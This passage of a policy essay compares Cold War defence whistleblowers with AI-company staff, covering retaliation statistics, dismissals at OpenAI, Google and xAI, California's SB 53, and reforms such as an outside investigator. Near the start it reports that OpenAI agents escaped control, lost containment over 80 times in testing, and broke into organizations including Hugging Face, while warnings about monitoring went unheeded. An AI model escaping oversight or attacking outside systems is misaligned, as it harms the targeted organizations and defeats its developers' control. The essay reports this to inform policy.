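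California's lawsuit could get further, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The opening pages of the complaint, which set out the state's case, do not mention the dismissals. But if the suit goes to trial, a judge may have to decide whether OpenAI monitored its tests adequately, the issue the two employees had warned about.

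By early December no lawsuit by Korbak, Balesni or Wang had come to light.

### Critics who kept their jobs

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator in his spare time in late 2023 and found that it produced violent and sexual pictures from harmless requests. He reported this inside Microsoft, which declined to withdraw the product. He then posted an open letter online, took it down when the company's lawyers told him to, and wrote to members of Congress. In March 2024 he sent letters to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and spoke to CNBC. Within days Microsoft, where he still worked, had blocked some of the requests he had complained about.

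Jones's complaint was unusually easy to check because anyone with access to the product could enter the same prompts and see the results. He also did not need to reveal internal documents to make his case. Microsoft would have gained little by disputing his facts and would have looked bad dismissing him while reporters were reproducing the pictures.

Criticizing a company as part of a large group also seems fairly safe. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a public call to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Wang had coined the word "pacing", which the petition made popular, but this is a weak explanation for her dismissal because OpenAI kept hundreds of people who had signed. The petition was also not a hard test of the company's tolerance, since some AI executives were calling for a slowdown too.

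Collective pressure has sometimes changed a company's plans. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which Google's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025. In 2025, Fortune reported, former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's restructuring. They said it would end those officials' power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. The next month, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control.

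OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is harder to credit to its staff. The company canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and, by late October, had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Employees had put pressure on the company, but so had lawmakers and the organizations its agents had broken into. Two employees had raised the monitoring problem before the attack, but the executives kept to their schedule.

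### Resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the first and largest stage of training models. He said he wanted no part in a rush to build AI that can improve itself, because it might escape human control and kill everyone. His resignation letter drew more than 100 million views on X within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The speaker of the New York City Council invited him and representatives of the AI companies to a hearing in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

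Anthropic has taken no known action against him. That was relatively easy for the company because he warned about the whole industry and did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a particular fault. A competitor's models carried out the attack that helped persuade him to leave.

Several people have left OpenAI in a similar way. Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products," and joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo suspected other safety staff who left around then also thought OpenAI was not ready for the systems it was building, though he could not speak for all of them. In February 2026 a researcher quit over the company's plan for advertising in ChatGPT, explaining in The New York Times that she feared it could manipulate users. David Robinson resigned in October 2026. None of these departures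 led to a reported reprisal.

Companies do not always sue even employees who copy documents. Frances Haugen left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal research on the harm its products did, and gave them to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal. Facebook attacked her conclusions but did not sue her. She had gone to a regulator with a lawyer's help, and a suit would have drawn more attention to the documents. The company, now called Meta, has been harsher since, as in its action against Wynn-Williams.

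A company has much less left to threaten once someone has resigned, but she also loses access to the evidence. Coxon can keep warning about the industry for years, but he can no longer see what Anthropic's next model does in testing.

### Leaking and misconduct as grounds for dismissal

| Dismissed | Concern | Company's stated ground | Worker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Risks of language models; treatment of minorities | She resigned; unsuitable email | She did not resign |
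| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru | Moved confidential files out | She was exposing unfair treatment |
| Blake Lemoine, Google, 2022 | A chatbot he thought sentient | Broke data security rules | The public needed to know |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security | Leaked information | The document held nothing sensitive |
| Product policy executive, OpenAI, 2026 | Erotica in ChatGPT | Sex discrimination | The accusation is false |
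| Devin Kim, xAI, lawsuit filed 2026 | Grok's safeguards | No detailed answer by mid-June 2026 | xAI punished his warnings |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Monitoring of models; outside scrutiny | Mishandled sensitive information | They shared nothing confidential |

In four of these seven cases, the company accused the worker of mishandling information. No company said it objected to the concern itself.

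A suspicious reader will see an accusation of breaching confidentiality as a pretext. AI companies have sweeping confidentiality rules, and researchers talk to outsiders constantly, so a manager who wants to remove a critic can probably find a violation. The accusation also damages the critic's credibility, and the company can decline to give details because they are confidential.

But a company that enforced its confidentiality rules fairly would also dismiss a disproportionate number of critics. People who think their employer is ignoring a danger have more reason than their colleagues to consult outside experts or keep copies of documents, so they will break those rules more often. Lemoine, for example, plainly broke them.

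To tell whether an employer dismissed a critic for sharing information or for complaining, someone would have to compare the critic's treatment with that of colleagues who shared similar information but had never complained. The employer holds those records. Aschenbrenner and the three researchers dismissed in 2026 all say their conduct was normal at OpenAI, and the company's files could confirm or refute that.

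We also cannot tell from these cases how often AI staff suffer for speaking up. We know about these people because they or someone close to them went to the press. An engineer whose manager fixed the problem has no reason to do that, and one who accepted a settlement may not be allowed to.

No court is known to have ruled on whether an AI developer dismissed someone for giving a safety warning. Kim's is the only one of the seven cases known to have led to a lawsuit. Skilled AI researchers can usually find well-paid work elsewhere, so they have little reason to spend years in litigation, and an employer that settles early can keep its records private. If Kim's case goes far enough, xAI will have to explain under oath why it dismissed him, which Google and OpenAI have never had to do for the people in this table.

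## How well the C-5 cases predict the treatment of AI staff

People remember Durham and Fitzgerald because their employers handled them badly. If Lockheed had corrected its records when Durham first complained, he would have had no reason to testify and nobody would have written about him. Nor would we know about a colleague who noticed the same missing parts and said nothing. In both cases a critic who was largely right lost his position, but two cases cannot show how often this happened, even at Lockheed.

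Collections of AI cases have the same weakness. AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories* draws on a search that found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies. By March 2026, AIWI had published 22 of them. Six name the whistleblower, and AIWI reports that all six affected the company in some way. But a warning that changed nothing would seldom have attracted enough attention to be included. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

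### How often employers retaliate

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits covering 1996 to 2004, kept companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million. They then searched about 800 news reports for each case. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board acted first. Employees did so in 26 of these, more than auditors (16) or the SEC (10).

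About 17 of the employees gave their names, and 82 percent of those said the company had fired them, forced them out or sharply cut their responsibilities. One was George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, who alienated his co-workers and said he would not blow the whistle again. With so few people, one different outcome would change the rate by about six points.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases, a range that allows for those with unclear evidence. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of about half the whistleblowers but helped the careers of at least 17 percent.

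Both studies covered whistleblowers who had become known, whereas surveys cover the whole workforce. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), the tribunal for federal staff, surveyed random samples of federal employees in 1992 and 2010. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) reports that about 36 percent of employees identified as the source of a report said in 2010 that management had punished or threatened them in the past year, compared with 37 percent in 1992. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that in a 1980 survey, 55 percent of identified sources said nothing had happened to them, and about 11 percent said management had given them credit.

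The lowest rate comes from the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, in which 22 percent of US workers who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation. This figure is from a summary by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals.

| Source | Whose experience it counts | Share reporting retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | About 17 named employees who exposed major frauds, 1996–2004 | 82% |
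| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers, 1978–2020 | 57–67% |
| MSPB, 2010 survey | Federal employees identified as the source of a report | 36%, including threats |
| National Business Ethics Survey, 2011 | US workers who reported any wrongdoing | 22% |

Publicity alone could produce most of this spread. Suppose 1,000 workers report a problem and their employers punish 220 of them. If one in ten of the punished workers becomes publicly known, but only one in a hundred of the others, the public hears about 22 workers who were punished and 8 who were not. Retaliation appears in 73 percent of the known cases, although the true rate is 22 percent. These publicity rates are invented, but reporters have more reason to write about a worker whose employer has fired her.

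Some of the difference is probably real, because a company accused of a major fraud has more to lose than an agency accused of running a program badly. The federal surveys also miss some of the worst outcomes, because MSPB surveyed current federal employees and so missed people who had been fired and were no longer in the workforce. Every rate in the table depends partly on workers' own accounts, and someone who gets a poor appraisal after complaining may see it as revenge even if she would have received it anyway.

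None of these studies measured retaliation at AI developers. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a study that put the share of AI workers who keep quiet about safety concerns at 82 percent and attributed their silence to fear for their reputations. Their fear may be greater or smaller than the actual risk. AIWI and Coventry University have invited staff at six frontier developers to take an anonymous survey on what stops them from speaking up. The survey could help, though people with a grievance may be more likely to respond.

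Until someone has better data, it is reasonable to guess that between a fifth and a third of engineers who report a problem only to their manager will be penalized, many of them in minor ways. The rates for well-known whistleblowers are probably a better guide for an engineer whose name is in the newspapers and whose warning threatens a release.

Most AI insiders who go to the press now do so anonymously. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 16 anonymous disclosures about AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over almost a decade. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Durham and Fitzgerald testified under their own names, so their cases are a poor guide to what happens to anonymous insiders.

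### Managers, penalties and stated reasons

When Durham complained, Lockheed's managers were worried about deadlines, late penalties and a shortage of cash. Managers at AI developers face similar pressure whenever a warning would delay a release, as the two OpenAI employees found when they asked for better monitoring. A warning is therefore about as likely to be ignored now as it was in 1969. Unlike Lockheed's production line, AI developers employ people specifically to look for dangers. But the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research in which workplace culture kept engineers from acting on risks they recognized. The main improvement is that California's anonymous channel should carry a safety evaluator's report past her manager to the directors.

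Penalties short of dismissal are probably still the most common. In MSPB's 2010 survey, about 400 people said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal. Of these, 64 percent said colleagues or managers had shunned them, 50 percent said they had received a poor appraisal and 46 percent said they had been given worse duties, much as Fitzgerald was when he was assigned to work on a bowling alley. Only 9 percent said their agency had fired them, though the survey would have missed most people who had been fired. One AI insider, quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination."

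The AI cases that reach the press look harsher because most are dismissals. This is partly due to publicity and partly due to the law. Fitzgerald had job protection, so the Air Force needed a reorganization to remove him, whereas a private developer can dismiss an at-will employee immediately. AI developers are therefore less likely to conduct long campaigns like the one against Fitzgerald and more likely to dismiss employees suddenly.

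For the same reason, AI developers have little need to pretend they are saving money. They are more likely to accuse a critic of mishandling information, and they have good tools for finding a violation. AIWI cites a report that OpenAI's security team fed news articles into a custom version of ChatGPT, which compared them with internal messages, email and documents to identify who had access to leaked information. A company with real secrets has a legitimate use for such a tool. But being accused of leaking does more lasting harm than having one's post abolished, because every other developer guards its secrets too and may hesitate to hire the person accused.

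### Colleagues with something to lose

An engineer who gives a general warning about AI has less reason to fear hostility from colleagues than Durham had. Durham worked among people whose wages depended on Lockheed, when the company's survival was in doubt. Most of the people around an engineer in San Francisco could find another employer, and hundreds of her colleagues may have signed petitions asking for more caution.

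But if a warning about a particular model delays a release or lowers the company's valuation, colleagues who hold equity could lose far more than a month's wages. Beri and Baker found that the prospect of losing social standing had weighed on 47 to 77 percent of the whistleblowers they studied, and they expect the social consequences to be serious in AI because the industry is tight-knit. Four of their 30 cases involved death threats. In one of the four, the whistleblower had exposed wrongdoing at GE Aircraft Engines, part of the company that built the C-5's engines.

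### Checking the facts and getting a remedy

Within six months of Durham's testimony, GAO staff had confirmed that aircraft were missing parts. An AI engineer is much less likely to get that kind of confirmation, because a developer may have millions of customers, none of whom can demand to see its training logs.

The work of Dyck and colleagues suggests how much routine access to information helps in exposing fraud. Industry regulators and similar bodies first exposed 20 of the 152 frauds, twice as many as the SEC did. These regulators already collect detailed information as part of their normal work, so they can come across a fraud while looking for something else. No American regulator yet has comparable access to frontier models.

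An outside evaluator can sometimes fill part of the gap. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut its safety evaluations from months to days. AIWI notes that METR, which had tested OpenAI's models, corroborated this. But METR knew only what OpenAI had shown it.

An AI engineer is more likely than Durham was to have a legal claim, but she may never use it. In 2010, 26 percent of federal employees who perceived reprisal did nothing about it. Only 9 percent complained to the Office of Special Counsel and 4 percent to the Merit Systems Protection Board, although Congress had protected them since 1978. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that OpenAI dismissed its product policy executive in retaliation, and that her colleagues will conclude that speaking up is risky. California's burden-shifting rule would reduce what such a worker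 has to prove, but she would still have to sue to get the company's records.

### What helps and hurts AI staff

Scarce skills help AI staff most after a dismissal. Devin Kim, who is suing xAI, now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). AIWI finds that many of the whistleblowers it covers founded nonprofits or stayed in the field. Employees in the fraud study had fewer job options, and many said they had to leave their industry and sometimes their town. The lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer who exposed fraud at Xerox, predicted that Bingham would never work in corporate America again.

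High pay can make it easier or harder for an engineer to report a safety concern. An engineer with several years' savings can afford a lawyer and a long search for work. But if most of her wealth is in shares she cannot sell without the company's permission, she may have more to lose than Durham did. The company has less power over staff who can sell their shares on a stock exchange. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests how much some researchers would give up if they became unwelcome at the large developers.

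Press interest helps an engineer whose story is easy to tell. Meta revised its rules on chatbots' conversations with children after Reuters obtained them, and it confirmed that the document was real. A disputed estimate of whether a model could help make a weapon is much harder to report, especially if the evidence is secret.

These differences make an AI engineer more likely than Durham to recover from losing her job, but less likely to have anyone establish that she was right. The second point matters more to many people. Employees in MSPB's survey cared more about whether the agency would act on a report than about what might happen to them for making it.

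### Durham at an AI developer in 2026

Suppose Durham works for a large frontier developer in San Francisco that has no federal contracts. As he did at Lockheed, he compares what the records list as finished with what is actually there. He tells his managers about the gaps, loses his position and resigns. He then goes to the state Attorney General and testifies to a Senate subcommittee.

In the first case, he is a safety evaluator. The release record for a new model lists 12 tests for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, but the computer logs show that three of them never ran. Assessing these risks is his job, so SB 53 clearly covers him. If the company promised the tests in its published safety framework, he can report a breach of the framework. If the framework did not mention them, he can still report a danger if he has reasonable cause to believe it meets the Act's catastrophic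 threshold. Reporting the breach is much safer for him, because he needs only the framework and the logs and does not have to estimate how many people the model might kill.

A production engineer who installs finished models on an AI developer's servers might find that a filter for weapons questions is recorded as in place but is missing from the copy serving customers. The engineer's job probably falls outside SB 53's definition of a covered employee, although the engineer could argue that installing safeguards means managing risk. An engineer who isn't covered would then have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law.

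| Report | Safety evaluator | Production engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of SB 53, to managers or the Attorney General | SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect him | Section 1102.5 protects him |
| Catastrophic danger that breaks no law, to managers or the Attorney General | SB 53 protects him | Probably no protection |
| Breach of SB 53, in testimony to the Senate | Section 1102.5 should protect him | Section 1102.5 should protect him |
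| Catastrophic danger that breaks no law, in testimony to the Senate | Uncertain | Probably no protection |
| Either subject, to a newspaper | Neither law protects him | Neither law protects him |

Section 1102.5 covers testimony before a public body holding a hearing, which should include a congressional subcommittee. But Durham had lost his position and resigned before he testified in 1971, so his claim would depend on his complaints to his managers, which both California laws can protect.

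The production engineer's case depends on what the company has published. If its framework promises the filter, or if it has told the public that the filter is working, the missing filter may violate SB 53. If only an internal engineering plan mentions the filter, the company may have broken no law. The engineer therefore has to judge whether a rule applies, which is the kind of question on which the GAO found Durham least reliable. The law still protects an employee who is reasonably mistaken, and a court would probably have found Durham's belief about the missing parts reasonable. His later claim about parts that had not been heat-treated would have been riskier, because he had little evidence for it.

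In either job, he would have to prove that his managers knew about his report, that they penalized him, and that the report contributed to the penalty. He told them himself, so he could easily show that they knew. Losing his position counts as a penalty. To recover pay from after he resigned, he would probably also have to show that the company had made staying intolerable. To show that the report contributed to the penalty, he would rely on timing, any earlier appraisals that praised his work, and whatever his managers wrote to each other.

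The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed him anyway. It might say that it had reorganized his department, or that he had copied the test logs onto a personal device. The second defense is more dangerous to him, but the company could not use it if he had described the logs to the Attorney General without copying them.

An ordinary Pentagon contract would help the production engineer most, because section 4701 can then protect a warning about a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. Without such a contract, he might win his case and still never learn whether anyone had installed the filter.

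### Fitzgerald and an AI contract

Suppose Fitzgerald worked at the Pentagon today, overseeing a $200 million agreement for AI prototypes, and a senator asked him in public whether the cost had doubled and whether the system failed its safety tests. If he said yes to both, federal law would protect him as long as he reasonably believed that he was disclosing gross waste or a substantial and specific danger, even though finding such problems was his job. Once he showed that his testimony had contributed to a penalty, the burden of proof would shift to the department.

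He would have stronger legal protection than the engineers whose work he was checking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that American law generally protects public employees better than private ones, although private companies build most of the leading models. His protection would be weaker at an intelligence agency, where separate rules apply, and he could not give classified test results to anyone who lacked clearance.

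The law would not guarantee him an easier career, because the department could still move him to minor projects and he would have to decide whether to fight each change. He might also know less than the real Fitzgerald did. The Air Force had years of Lockheed's cost reports, while an official who buys access to a finished model may not see how the company trained it.

### Testing the proposed reforms

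There is little evidence for LawAI's argument that forbidding retaliation is an efficient way to encourage people to come forward. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led employees to expose more fraud. Employees exposed 21 of 114 frauds before the Act and 5 of 38 after it. Five cases are too few to prove that the Act failed, but legislators should not assume that a ban on retaliation will be enough.

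**Wider coverage.** Extending SB 53 to all staff and contractors would protect a production engineer like Durham when he reports a danger that breaks no law. It would not help someone like Fitzgerald, whom federal law already covers. Companies object that more people could then make unfounded claims. Durham's case shows that this can happen, since his ten small requisitions gave the GAO a good deal of work. The fraud study offers some reassurance. In healthcare, where rewards give employees an unusually strong reason to report fraud, 37 percent of shareholder suits were dismissed or settled cheaply, compared with 58 percent in other industries. But investors brought these suits, so they are only indirect evidence about employees' complaints.

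Both histories strongly support protecting reports of dangers that break no law. Lockheed's method of billing for progress payments was lawful, and a cost overrun is not a crime, so a law limited to illegal conduct would not have covered much of what the two men said. The objection is that "danger" is vague and researchers disagree about it. A LawAI (2025) comment on California's draft policy report proposes using the federal standard of a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific danger." Federal experience suggests that this standard need not produce a large number of complaints. In 2010, only about 5 percent of federal employees who had seen wrongdoing said the most serious example was a danger of this kind. The share would surely be higher at AI developers, where many people are paid to look for dangers, but requiring a specific danger would still exclude general unease about AI.

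**Interim reinstatement** would let a court or agency order an employer to take a worker back while the case is pending. Fitzgerald waited about twelve and a half years to get his old post back, and an early order would have kept him on the payroll. It might not have restored his influence, because the Air Force had already taken away his important work. Durham would have needed to apply before he resigned.

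At an AI developer, the main objection to ordering an engineer's return to work before her case is decided is the risk of leaks. A company that believes she has passed its model designs to outsiders has good reason to keep her out of its systems, and a judge cannot tell in the first week whether that belief is true. The judge could instead order the company to keep paying her and let her equity keep vesting while her access stays suspended. A large developer can easily afford one salary, even if it later wins the case, but the engineer could no longer monitor the model that worried her.

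**An outside investigator** is probably the reform that would help AI staff most, because it addresses the step at which they are worst off compared with Durham. Beri and Baker propose an office that would accept anonymous tips, advise people who are unsure whether to report, and pay whistleblowers a share of any fines. Rewards do seem to work. Employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds in the 2009 study but only 14 percent of those in other industries. Yet only 16 percent of federal employees told MSPB that a cash award would be important to their decision, while 97 percent said the same about a danger to people's lives. People may be reluctant to admit that money matters to them, or it may matter mainly when the sums are very large. In either case, a share of fines would not reward people who report dangers that break no law, because there would be no fine to share.

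The office would also need the right to enter a company, read its logs and rerun its tests. Developers could benefit too, because an investigation can show that a complaint is overstated or wrong. The GAO confirmed Durham's report of missing parts, but it also reduced his fastener figure by about two-thirds and cleared Lockheed over the requisitions.

Such an office would be expensive. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, and critics say the 30 to 50 staff who sift the tips are far too few. An AI office would get fewer tips, but it would need people who could earn a great deal at the companies they were investigating. It would also attract spies if it kept copies of model weights or test results on biological weapons. Investigators could reduce that risk by working on the company's premises and leaving the most sensitive files there. The GAO's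 staff worked on site when they watched Lockheed test its metal parts.
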